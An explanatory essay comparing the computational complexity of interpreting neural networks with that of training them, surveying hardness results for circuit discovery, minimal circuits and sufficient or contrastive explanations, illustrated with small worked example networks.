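# Is Interpreting a Neural Network Computationally Harder than Training It?

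## Training, interpreting, and three senses of "harder"

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples. Interpretability researchers study the trained network to work out which of its parts produce a behaviour, or why it gave a particular answer to a particular input. Both tasks take computing time, and they can be compared using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Anyone who builds a network already has enough computing power to train it. If inspecting the network takes about as much computation as training did, they can inspect it too, but if the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network, inspecting a large one will be infeasible.

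### A network small enough to write out

Most of the theorems concern the multi-layer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of network. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies the numbers coming in by weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The usual choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. Units sit in layers, each feeding the next. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use inputs made of zeros and ones and a final unit that outputs 1 if its total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Here is such a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

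- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = 1 if h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The network outputs 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. On (1, 0), the final total is 0.5, so the output is 1. On (1, 1), the hidden neurons take the values 2 and 1, the total is −0.5, and the output is 0. Nine numbers define the network, six weights and three biases.

To train this network, one would leave the nine numbers blank, supply the four possible inputs with their correct answers, and search for values that bring the error below a target. The standard method is gradient descent. It starts from random values, calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the error, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. (An output that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow, so engineers train with a smooth version of it.)

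Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but describing the same network after training takes millions of weights. People who work with these systems understand the code well enough to teach it and adapt it to new tasks, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to explain how the weights turn a photograph into the label "cat". Their explanation is that the network's knowledge of cats comes from the data rather than the code, and the world the data describe may not be compressible. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play in tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go.

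This intuition is a good starting point, but it concerns length, which is a poor guide to how much computation a task takes. A ten-line program can run for a century, while a computer can sort a billion entries in minutes. Understanding a recipe is also different from carrying it out, and the money is spent on carrying it out. Lillicrap and Kording left open two possibilities for a network trained on a complex task. It might be impossible to understand, in which case researchers could look for a proof of that, or it might be too hard for people but within reach of a superhuman AI. Complexity theory is one place to look for the proof, but someone must first turn "understand" into a problem with a definite answer.

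### What one can ask of a finished network

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) treats interpretation as many different queries, most of them about circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that supposedly produces a behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it gives the same output as the full network on the inputs it covers, and sufficient if it does so with the rest of the network deleted.

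If we delete h₂ from the two-neuron network and feed in (1, 0), the total is still 0.5 and the output is still 1, so h₁ alone is a sufficient circuit for that input. On (1, 1), the full network outputs 0, but h₁ alone gives a total of 1.5 and an output of 1, so the circuit is faithful locally but not globally. A local claim covers one input or a known finite set of inputs, and a global claim covers every possible input. Testing a circuit on a dataset, however large, establishes only a local claim unless the dataset contains every input.

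Other questions are about the input. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the network's decision whatever the other features are. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that accepts and rejects papers by machine. "It has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points" is a sufficient reason for a rejection if the machine would reject every paper with those two features. Some decisions have no short sufficient reason. In the two-neuron network, knowing x₁ alone never determines the output, because x₂ can still flip it, and vice versa. The only sufficient reason is the entire input, so more computation would not find a shorter one.

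One can also skip explanation and ask whether a stated property holds on every input, in which case the answer is either yes or a counterexample. For example, a bank might want to check that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal.

### From brute force to complexity classes

The obvious way to answer all of these questions is to try every possibility. A network of 30 neurons has 2³⁰ subsets of neurons, or about 1.07 billion, and a computer that tests a million a second can test them all in 18 minutes. With 60 neurons, the same computer needs about 36,500 years. With 300, the subsets outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Global claims take even more work, because each candidate circuit has to match the network on every input. For a network with 30 neurons and 30 binary inputs, the computer would have to check about a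 billion candidates on about a billion inputs each, which would also take about 36,500 years.

Complexity theorists contrast this growth with polynomial growth, where the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. The cube of 300, for example, is only 27 million. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Checking whether one circuit matches the network on one input is in P, because it only requires running each one once.

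NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that is quick to check. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, which is slow to solve but takes seconds to check. The question "Does this network contain a circuit of at most ten neurons that reproduces its output on this input?" is in NP because the circuit is the certificate.

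In coNP problems, the "no" answers have short certificates. One example is the question "Do these three features fix the decision?" A single input that shares the three features but gets a different decision proves that they do not, but nobody knows a short, general way to prove that they do.

Combining the two gives Σ2p, the class of problems of the form "there is an object such that, for all inputs, a condition holds". An example is "Is there a set of at most ten features that fixes the decision?" Even when a set is proposed, checking that it fixes the decision is itself a coNP problem. Another example is "Is there a small circuit that is faithful on every input?" Theorists believe that Σ2p is strictly harder than NP.

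Counting problems belong to the class #P. One example is counting how many completions make the network output 1 after a few features are fixed. Dividing that count by the number of all completions gives the probability that the network outputs 1 when the remaining features are random. Theorists believe exact counting is even harder than Σ2p, but running the network on a random sample gives a rough estimate of the probability with little computation.

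Describing how hard training is requires one more complexity class, because weights are real numbers. The problem of deciding whether any nine weights bring a network's error on four given examples below 0.01 may not be in NP, because the weights that work might need too many digits to write down as a certificate. The class ∃R (short for "existential theory of the reals") consists of problems no harder than deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP, and theorists suspect that it is larger.

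### What "hard" and "complete" mean

Membership in a complexity class sets only an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. NP includes everything in P, so it contains many easy problems. To show that a problem is hard, theorists use a reduction, which is an efficient translation of one problem into another.

The usual starting point is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula. Every problem in NP translates into SAT, and SAT translates into a question about networks. If true is 1 and false is 0, one ReLU unit can compute "x and y" as max(0, x + y − 1). Similarly, "x or y" is 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y), and "not x" is 1 − x. Connecting these pieces to match the formula gives a network of roughly the formula's size that outputs 1 on exactly the assignments that satisfy it. So a fast way to tell whether any given network outputs 1 on some input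 of 0s and 1s would also solve SAT quickly, and with it every problem in NP.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. This is worst-case hardness. Under standard assumptions, it rules out an algorithm that is efficient on every instance, though one could still be efficient on typical instances. The networks in the translation above were made by rewriting logical formulas as weights, without any training. A trained network, such as one that has learned to recognise cats, may be nothing like them.

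The main standard assumption is that P and NP differ, which most computer scientists believe but no one has yet proved. In late November 2026, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put the odds that they differ at 96% (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% when they proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

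A hard problem may still have an easier version that is good enough. One option is approximation, such as accepting a circuit with at most five more neurons than the smallest one, or at most twice as many. Approximation can also mean accepting an algorithm that gives wrong answers in a small share of cases. Adolfi and colleagues test their queries against five notions of approximation, because a problem can be hard to approximate in one sense but easier in another.

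Another option is to confine the exponential growth to a quantity that stays small in practice, such as the number of layers or the size of the circuit. Finding a circuit of 10 neurons in a network of 1,000 by trying every set of ten means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates. An algorithm that took 2¹⁰ × 1,000 steps would need only about a million, and doubling the size of the network would only double that number. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if it has an algorithm like this, with a running time that is exponential in the small quantity but polynomial in everything else. W[1]-hard problems have no such algorithm unless the classes FPT and W[1] are equal.

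That assumption has lost some support lately. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has been refuted, held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes time exponential in the number of variables. If true, it would have implied that FPT and W[1] differ. They may still differ, but W[1]-hardness results now rest on a somewhat less secure assumption than when they were proved.

### Harder in which sense

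Someone who says that interpreting a network is harder than training it might mean that interpretation is in a higher complexity class, uses more computing in practice, or takes more work by people or by AI systems acting in their place. One of these can be true while the others are false.

A problem's complexity class does not determine how much computation it takes in practice. SAT is NP-complete, yet solvers handle many of the formulas that engineers care about. A million steps of gradient descent on a huge network is a polynomial-time computation, but it can occupy a data centre for months. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are an extreme case. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reported that Anthropic's version beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables, so this major theoretical result does not lower anyone's computing costs.

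Comparing complexity classes across the two tasks also needs care, because "polynomial" refers to the size of different inputs. The input to a training problem is a dataset and an untrained architecture, while the input to an interpretation problem is a trained network. Adolfi and colleagues similarly warn that results about learning networks are hard to predict from results about interpreting them, because the formal set-ups differ.

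In practice, the computation needed to interpret a network depends on how many decisions are explained. A developer trains a network once, but a local explanation covers one decision, so explaining a million decisions one at a time takes a million times as much computation as explaining one. A method that needs far less computation than training for each explanation can therefore need more in total.

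Labour is the hardest of the three to measure. Gradient descent runs largely unattended once someone has written the code and gathered the data. The search for circuits has been what Adolfi and colleagues call "manual-intensive". Researchers pick a behaviour, guess at a mechanism and design a test for it. If AI agents take over that work, it will count as computation instead of labour. Some of the work has no complexity class, because "what does this neuron represent, in terms a person would find helpful?" is not yet a formal problem. Barceló and colleagues likewise present their own approach as a formal counterpart to a subjective idea, not as the right definition of interpretability.

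## The case that it is harder: finding the smallest circuit

Training by gradient descent takes a fairly predictable amount of time. Engineers choose the number of steps, and each step takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network and the number of examples it processes. Suppose that interpreting the network means finding the smallest part of it that reproduces some behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. They also classified many variants of the problem and found that most are hard too.

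### A template for circuit queries

Adolfi and colleagues generate their queries from one template. The algorithm receives a multi-layer perceptron and must return a circuit that agrees with it, or report that no suitable circuit exists. The queries differ in what they require of the circuit. It may have to agree with the network on one given input (local) or on every possible input (global). It may be limited to a given number of neurons (bounded), it may be any size (unbounded), or it may have to be the smallest circuit of its kind in the network. A query can also require the circuit to be minimal, meaning that removing any set of its neurons would stop it from agreeing with the network.

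A minimal circuit cannot be trimmed any further, but it is not necessarily the smallest circuit that does the job. A completely different circuit elsewhere in the network might do it with a tenth of the neurons.

Finding a sufficient circuit is trivial if it can be any size and need not be minimal, because the whole network is a sufficient circuit for everything it does. The problem is hard only because the circuit must be small. Researchers want small circuits because a person has to read them, and a circuit containing 90% of the network's neurons explains very little.

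### Why small circuits are hard to find

The hardness proof for sufficient circuits starts from a well-known NP-complete problem about cliques. In a group of 1,000 people, some of whom know each other, are there 20 who all know one another? Adolfi and colleagues translate any such group into a network with four layers:

- one input neuron, which receives a 1;
- a neuron for each person, which copies the input;
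- a neuron for each pair of acquaintances, which computes max(0, a + b − 1) and so equals 1 only if the neurons for both people are present;
- an output neuron, which adds up the pairs, subtracts 189, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero.

The full network outputs 1 whenever the group contains at least 190 pairs of acquaintances. A sufficient circuit of at most 212 neurons needs the input neuron, the output neuron and at least 190 working pair neurons, which leaves room for only 20 people. Twenty people can form exactly 190 pairs, so all 20 must know one another. The network therefore contains a circuit of this size exactly when the group contains a clique of 20. A fast method for finding small circuits could thus be used to find cliques quickly, and so to solve every problem in NP quickly.

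Since the query is also in NP, the bounded local query is NP-complete.

The same network shows that the global query is at least as hard. The network has only one binary input, and when that input is 0, the full network and all of its circuits output 0. A circuit that works when the input is 1 therefore works for every input.

### From one input to all of them

In general, though, the global query is harder than this. To show it, Adolfi and colleagues start from a problem about logical formulas made of many short terms, such as "x and not y and z". A formula is true if at least one of its terms is true, and some formulas are true whatever values the variables take. The problem is to decide whether such an always-true formula can be cut down to at most k of its terms and still always be true. This problem is Σ2p-hard.

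The corresponding network has a pair of neurons for each term, plus one neuron that forces every faithful circuit to keep all the neurons carrying the variables. Faithful circuits can differ only in which terms they keep, so finding a small global circuit means finding a small set of terms. The bounded global query is Σ2p-complete.

This matters in practice because researchers can translate a local query into SAT and run a solver on it. If Σ2p is harder than NP, global queries have no efficient translation into SAT.

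Adolfi and colleagues think the gap partly explains what researchers call interpretability illusions, in which a circuit matches the network on a test dataset but diverges from it on other inputs. A test on a dataset establishes only a local claim, and the theorem also rules out an efficient general way to turn the result of an efficient local method into a small circuit that holds everywhere. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that the same gap separates local from global versions of their other queries, but they have proved it only for sufficient circuits.

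Removing inputs instead of neurons presents a similar obstacle. Simas (2026) proves in *Less Is Harder Than More* that when a system is given as a compact circuit, checking whether a single input can be removed without changing any decision is coNP-complete.

### Interventions, redundancy and counting

Running a circuit alone means setting the rest of the network to zero, and critics object that zero is an arbitrary value that may misrepresent how the circuit works in context. Adolfi and colleagues therefore also analyse queries that leave the circuit in place and intervene on it:

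- Ablation asks for a small set of neurons whose deletion changes the output.
- Clamping asks for a small set that changes the output when someone fixes all of its neurons at a given value.
- Patching copies in the values that some neurons take on a different input, and asks which small set is enough to produce that other input's output.

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, deleting h₂ flips the output on (1, 1) from 0 to 1, so h₂ alone is a solution to the ablation query. Patching in the value of h₂ on (1, 0) has the same effect, because that value is zero.

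Two more queries deal with redundancy. A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that overlaps with every sufficient circuit, so deleting it disrupts the behaviour whatever backup mechanisms the network has. The robustness query is whether the output stays the same when any k neurons in a chosen set are deleted.

| Query | On one input (local) | On every input (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of bounded size | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
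| Minimal sufficient circuit of bounded size | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | in P | open |
| Number of sufficient circuits of bounded size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Ablation, clamping or patching with a bounded set | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Quasi-minimal patching | in P | open |
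| Necessary circuit of bounded size | NP-hard, in Σ2p | NP-hard, in Σ2p |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Robustness, if the chosen set is small | FPT | FPT if the network also has few inputs |
| Neurons that respond to one concept | in P | open |

Local robustness is in coNP because a single damaging deletion refutes it. When the chosen set is the whole network, the robustness query is the ablation query with "yes" and "no" swapped.

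Counting a network's small circuits exactly is even harder than finding one. This is discouraging for a different reason, because a count would help a researcher decide whether a rough search is worth trying. Such a search has a good chance of finding a small circuit if the network contains a great many of them.

### Shallow networks and near misses

The clique construction shows that sufficient circuits are hard to find even in shallow networks. Its network has four layers, one input neuron, one output neuron and no weight larger than 1. The size of the requested circuit, 212, depends only on the size of the clique. Finding a clique is W[1]-hard when parameterized by the clique's size. So unless FPT equals W[1], no algorithm for finding sufficient circuits can confine its exponential growth to the network's depth, the number of input or output neurons, the largest weight, the circuit's size,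 or all of these together.

The construction uses very wide layers, with a neuron for each person and each pair of acquaintances. Limiting both depth and width would make the query fixed-parameter tractable, but only because this limits the total number of neurons, and brute force works on any network that is small enough.

Settling for a nearly optimal answer does not help much either. Adolfi and colleagues report that five kinds of compromise all fail for sufficient circuits, necessary circuits, ablation, clamping and patching. An algorithm could return a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any chosen percentage of it, taking longer for smaller percentages. It could also be correct on all but a few networks, correct with high probability on each network, or always correct but only usually fast.

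These results rule out less than they first appear to. For sufficient circuits, the proof rules out getting arbitrarily close to the smallest size, but not an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as the smallest. For necessary circuits, clamping and patching, the proofs do rule out every fixed multiple. "All but a few networks" limits the number of networks on which an algorithm may fail, not their share. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so an algorithm that failed on one network in a million would fail on too many to qualify as an approximation in this sense, and the theorem does not rule it out.

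### Easier questions and what they give up

Three of the queries in the table have efficient algorithms, and each is easy because it promises less.

A quasi-minimal circuit is a faithful circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. The algorithm of Adolfi and colleagues finds one by putting the neurons in some order and searching for a point where deleting the next neuron breaks the circuit. Such a point must exist, because the circuit is faithful with no neurons deleted and unfaithful with all of them deleted. The algorithm deletes the first half of the neurons and tests what remains. If the remainder is still faithful, there is a breaking point later in the order; otherwise, there is one in the first half. The algorithm keeps halving the search range until it has a faithful circuit and a neuron whose removal breaks it. Researchers can choose any order, such as deleting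 the neurons that seem to matter least first.

The algorithm guarantees nothing about the size of the circuit it returns. Every neuron in it except the breaking point might be superfluous. If the first neuron in the order is essential, the algorithm may return the whole network.

It is also easy to find neurons that respond to one concept, which neuroscientists call gnostic or "grandmother" neurons. The researcher supplies some inputs that contain the concept, some that do not, and an activation threshold. The algorithm then lists the neurons that reach the threshold on every input with the concept and on no input without it. These neurons track the concept on those examples, but the network may not use them. The algorithm can also test whether silencing each neuron changes the output, and it remains efficient with this test added.

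Checking robustness is tractable when the researcher suspects only a few neurons. With 20 neurons, a computer can try deleting every subset, because there are only about a million, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. The result applies only to the neurons in the chosen set.

### Four kinds of minimality in six components

Between a circuit with one known breaking point and the smallest circuit in the network there is a lot of middle ground. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, map it with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

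- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The network combines the six values by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs.

The six components have 64 subsets, few enough to check by hand, and 16 of them are faithful.

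| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example | How many of the 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some known component breaks it | v₁ to v₆ | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | 8 |
| Minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | 5 |
| Smallest | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ | 1 |

The whole network is quasi-minimal because deleting v₁ changes its output, even though v₆ does nothing. (Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example, but deleting any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal.) The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally minimal, since it fails if any single component is deleted. But deleting both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which is faithful alone, because v₂ and v₃ only cancel each other. The circuit v₂, v₄ can't be reduced this way, because neither component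 outputs x₂ without the other.

Every faithful circuit in this network is quasi-minimal, so quasi-minimality rules none of them out. The five minimal circuits describe two different mechanisms. One circuit reads x₂ directly through v₁. The other four do not contain v₁ and recover x₂ by cancelling x₁ out of x₁ XOR x₂. A researcher who found the circuit of v₂ and v₄ would have a correct account from which nothing could be removed, and no sign that a simpler one existed. Adolfi and colleagues make the related point that redundancy in real networks may make circuits easier to find but also produces competing explanations of the same behaviour.

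### How many checks each search needs

Hadad and colleagues compare search methods by how many times each must test whether a circuit is faithful. The binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs a logarithmic number of tests, which is about 20 for a network of a million components. A greedy search goes through the components once and deletes each one if the circuit stays faithful without it, which takes a million tests. A more thorough version repeats the pass until no more components can be deleted. It always ends at a locally minimal circuit, but in the worst case each pass deletes only one component, so the search takes about 500 billion tests.

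At a thousand tests a second, these searches would take a fiftieth of a second, 17 minutes and 16 years. Testing a circuit on a single input only requires running it, but testing it on a whole region of inputs requires a verification program and can take far longer.

Running more tests does not always produce a smaller circuit. In the six-component network, both greedy searches delete only v₆, whatever order they follow, because deleting any other single component breaks the circuit. This leaves five components when one would be enough. The binary search can find a smaller circuit because it deletes several components at once. If it works backwards from v₆, it deletes v₆, v₅ and v₄ in its first test and ends with v₁, v₂ and v₃, but if it starts from v₁, it returns the entire network.

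The greedy searches can return a circuit that is larger than the smallest one by any margin. In an example that builds on a construction by Hadad and colleagues, a network takes an input between 0 and 1. One neuron passes the input along, and the other 1,000 form 500 pairs whose members cancel each other out. Deleting one member of a pair breaks the output, so a greedy search keeps all 1,001 neurons, although the neuron that passes the input along is enough by itself.

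### When greedy removal is enough

These failures all occur because adding one component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, and adding another can make it faithful again. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if a faithful circuit stays faithful whatever components are added to it. Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, one greedy pass always ends at a minimal circuit.

To prove this, suppose the search ended at a circuit that contained a smaller faithful circuit. Then some component of the final circuit is not in the smaller one. When the search tested deleting that component, the other remaining components included the whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity, they formed a faithful circuit, so the search would have deleted the component. But the component is in the final circuit, so the final circuit cannot contain a smaller faithful one.

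Whether a test is monotonic depends on what happens to the components outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues give one set of conditions that guarantees it. The circuit's output must stay close to the network's across a region of inputs, while the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on a region at least as large. In addition, any combination of values that the components take on different inputs must also occur on some single input. This last condition is demanding, and the six-component network does not meet it because no input gives v₂ and v₃ different values, though a mixture can.

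Even a monotonic test does not make the smallest circuit easy to find. In the clique network every connection has a weight of 0 or 1, so adding neurons can never switch the output off, and a single greedy pass would find a minimal circuit. But that pass might end with 190 pairs of acquaintances that have no person in common. This circuit has 572 neurons (190 for pairs, 380 for people and the two end neurons), and removing any of them breaks it. A clique of 20 people would give a circuit of 212 neurons.

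The hardness theorems are therefore mostly about size. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is hard to find a minimal circuit, meaning one with no superfluous parts, below a given size. They left open whether it is hard to find one when any size will do, and if the test is monotonic, finding one takes only one check per component. A researcher who wants a minimal circuit of any size is in a much better position than one who needs the smallest circuit.

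Hadad and colleagues offer a method for finding the smallest circuit, and it can work well in practice. It uses blocking sets, which are sets of components such that no circuit can be faithful without at least one component from each set. If the test is monotonic, the smallest collection of components that includes at least one from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. Finding that collection is another NP-hard problem, but good solvers exist for it. Listing every blocking set can take exponential time, so the method starts with the smallest ones. Even an incomplete list gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, which a researcher can use to see how much smaller a known circuit could still get. On small image-recognition networks, some of the circuits from a single greedy pass matched the bound, so they were the smallest possible.

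### Why automated circuit discovery works at all

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues published an algorithm that automates the search for circuits. It tries removing the network's components one at a time, and leaves a component out if the behaviour changes by less than a set amount. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and has produced interesting circuits, which seems to conflict with the theorems.

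Adolfi and colleagues answer that the algorithm is solving an easier problem. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which have some of the advantages of ideal ones, since they reproduce the behaviour and contain at least one neuron whose removal is certain to break them. They think this also explains the method's known failures. Its circuits can be unfaithful on new inputs, because the method cannot ensure global faithfulness. They can contain many neurons that do nothing, because quasi-minimality allows it. The results can also vary widely between tasks and settings.

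The diagnosis is plausible, but the authors ran no experiments to test it. They infer what the algorithm finds from how fast it runs, but a fast algorithm can succeed on typical networks even if the problem is hard in the worst case. Greedy removal may also work better than the diagnosis implies. The monotonicity theorem shows that when the test is monotonic, a single pass can reach a minimal circuit, which is a much stronger result than a quasi-minimal one. It is unclear how often the tests researchers use are monotonic, and the cancelling pairs show how badly a greedy search can do when they are not.

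### Building a smaller network instead

Instead of looking for a small circuit inside the network, one could look for a new, smaller network that does the same job. This is also hard, even though the new network's weights can be anything. Lee (2026) proved this in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Given a target function described by a ReLU network and an error tolerance, it is NP-hard to compute the fewest hidden neurons that a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate the target within that tolerance. This is true even if the network has only one input and one output.

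Lee translates logical formulas into target functions. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the target is so close to zero that a network with no hidden neurons approximates it well enough. If some assignment does, the approximation needs at least two more hidden neurons than the network has inputs. An algorithm guaranteed only to come within a fixed multiple of the minimum would still have to distinguish these cases, since any multiple of zero is zero. In these constructed cases, then, it is hard to determine whether approximating the target takes any hidden neurons at all.

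## The case that it is harder: explaining and certifying a network's decisions

A circuit describes what happens inside a network. Someone whose loan application a network has refused is more likely to ask which facts in the application led to the refusal and what would have to change. A regulator might ask whether the network ever breaks a rule. Answering these questions doesn't require finding a circuit, but exact answers are also hard to compute in the worst case.

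### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's network reads five yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they have a high income, a clean credit record, savings and a guarantor, and whether they applied online. Each fact is a 1 or a 0, and the network computes:

- h₁ = max(0, income + record − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, savings + guarantor − 1)
- output = 1 (approve) if h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0, and 0 (refuse) otherwise

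The network approves anyone with both a high income and a clean record, and anyone with both savings and a guarantor. Applying online has no effect. The network refuses one online applicant who has a high income, a bad record, no savings and no guarantor.

The bad record and the lack of savings together are a sufficient reason for the refusal, because they block both routes to approval whatever the other three facts are. The bad record and the missing guarantor are another sufficient reason.

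A contrastive reason is a set of features that can flip the decision if they change while the rest stay the same. Here the record is a contrastive reason by itself, and so are savings and a guarantor together. The smallest contrastive reason gives the smallest change that would get the applicant the loan, which here is a clean record.

A set of features fixes the decision exactly when no change to the remaining features can flip it. So every sufficient reason includes at least one feature from every contrastive reason, which is why each of the two sufficient reasons above contains the record and either savings or the guarantor.

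Counting completions gives a weaker kind of explanation. If the record is bad, the other four facts can take 16 combinations, and the network refuses 12 of them. A bad record leads to refusal 75% of the time if the other facts are random.

### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues classified these questions for decision trees, linear models and ReLU networks. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch for each result until it reaches a decision. A linear model is a single unit that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

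| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips it? | in P | in P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | NP-complete | in P | Σ2p-complete |
| How many completions get approved? | in P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

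Linear models do well because each feature makes a separate contribution to the total. To find the smallest change, one sorts the features by how far flipping each would move the total towards the other decision, and flips them in that order. Sorting fails for the bank's network, where savings alone do nothing for the applicant but savings and a guarantor together reverse the decision. (Additive models, which a later section discusses, keep contributions separate by design, and that makes these problems easier.)

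Some of these tasks are hard for simple models too. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which many people regard as the most readable models. Counting completions exactly is as hard for a linear model as for a network. For linear models, an efficient algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the true count, but under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for networks. Random sampling still gives a rough estimate, but it cannot distinguish one approval in 10³⁰ completions from none.

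All the hardness results for networks hold with only a few layers. To find out whether depth matters, Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity, with the size of the change as the parameter assumed to be small. If a certain hierarchy of parameterized classes is strict and the weights do not have too many digits, finding the smallest change is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6.

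### Why finding is a level above checking

Checking a sufficient reason means checking that the network's decision stays the same for all completions of the input, a problem in coNP. Finding a small sufficient reason adds "there is a set" before that "for all", which moves the problem to Σ2p.

With 30 yes-or-no features, fixing a set of 10 leaves 20 free, so the set has about a million completions. A computer that runs the network a million times a second can check one set in about a second. But there are 30 million sets of 10, so checking them all would take about a year, and even with a tool that checked each set instantly, there would still be that many to choose from.

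The smallest change that alters a decision is easier to find because checking a proposed change, say to three features, takes only one run of the network. Finding a small circuit for one input is NP-complete for the same reason. So in the worst case, explaining a single decision by its input features is in a higher complexity class than finding a small circuit that reproduces it.

### Reasons that hold most of the time

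A strict sufficient reason may be too large to be useful. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that an attacker can often change an image classifier's answer by altering one small region of the picture. A sufficient reason has to fix enough pixels to leave no room for such a change anywhere, so it covers much of the image even if the object takes up only a corner.

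They therefore ask for a set of features that keeps the decision the same with at least a given probability when the other features are random. In the loan example, the bad record is such a reason if the required probability is 75% or less.

Finding a small set of this kind exactly is even harder than finding a strict reason. The problem is complete for NP^PP, which is roughly NP with access to a machine that can check whether a count passes a threshold. The difficulty comes partly from choosing the set and partly from computing its probability, and approximation makes only the second part easier.

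We can estimate the probability by sampling if we accept errors close to the threshold. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives the number of samples needed. With 220 random completions, we can tell a set that works at least 90% of the time from one that works less than 80% of the time, and be right with a probability of at least two thirds. By the same formula, about 2,800 completions bring the chance of error below one in a million. These numbers do not depend on how many features the network has.

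Choosing the set is still hard, even approximately. If the input has d features, an algorithm that returns all of them gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^0.99 unless P = NP, even if it is allowed errors near the threshold. This result is much stronger than the one for sufficient circuits, whose proof does not rule out an algorithm that always comes within a factor of two.

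Greedy removal is unreliable here too, because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability. The bank's network refuses 56% of all possible applications, but only 38% of those with a high income. Adding the applicant's high income to an empty explanation of the refusal therefore makes the explanation worse.

### Leaving out impossible inputs

Some completions never occur in practice. Suppose the bank asks for a guarantor only when an applicant has no savings, so no real applicant has both savings and a guarantor. Then the bad record alone determines the decision for every realistic applicant, and the explanation shrinks from two features to one.

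*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) analyses how this restriction affects complexity. Its running example is a decision tree that tells pictures of a 0 from pictures of a 1. A strict sufficient reason for calling a picture a 0 has to hold even if the unfixed pixels come from a photograph of a cat. To exclude such inputs, engineers use a second model, called an out-of-distribution detector, that identifies realistic pictures. Recognising realistic pictures is often harder than telling a 0 from a 1, so the detector may have to be a neural network even when the classifier is a tree.

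Amir and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of explanations, explaining the classifier on realistic inputs is at least as hard as explaining the detector. When the detector is a network, finding the smallest input change that alters a decision tree's output goes from P to NP-complete, and finding the tree's smallest sufficient reason goes from NP-complete to Σ2p-complete. Linear models also lose their advantage over networks. If the classifier is already a network, the complexity classes don't change.

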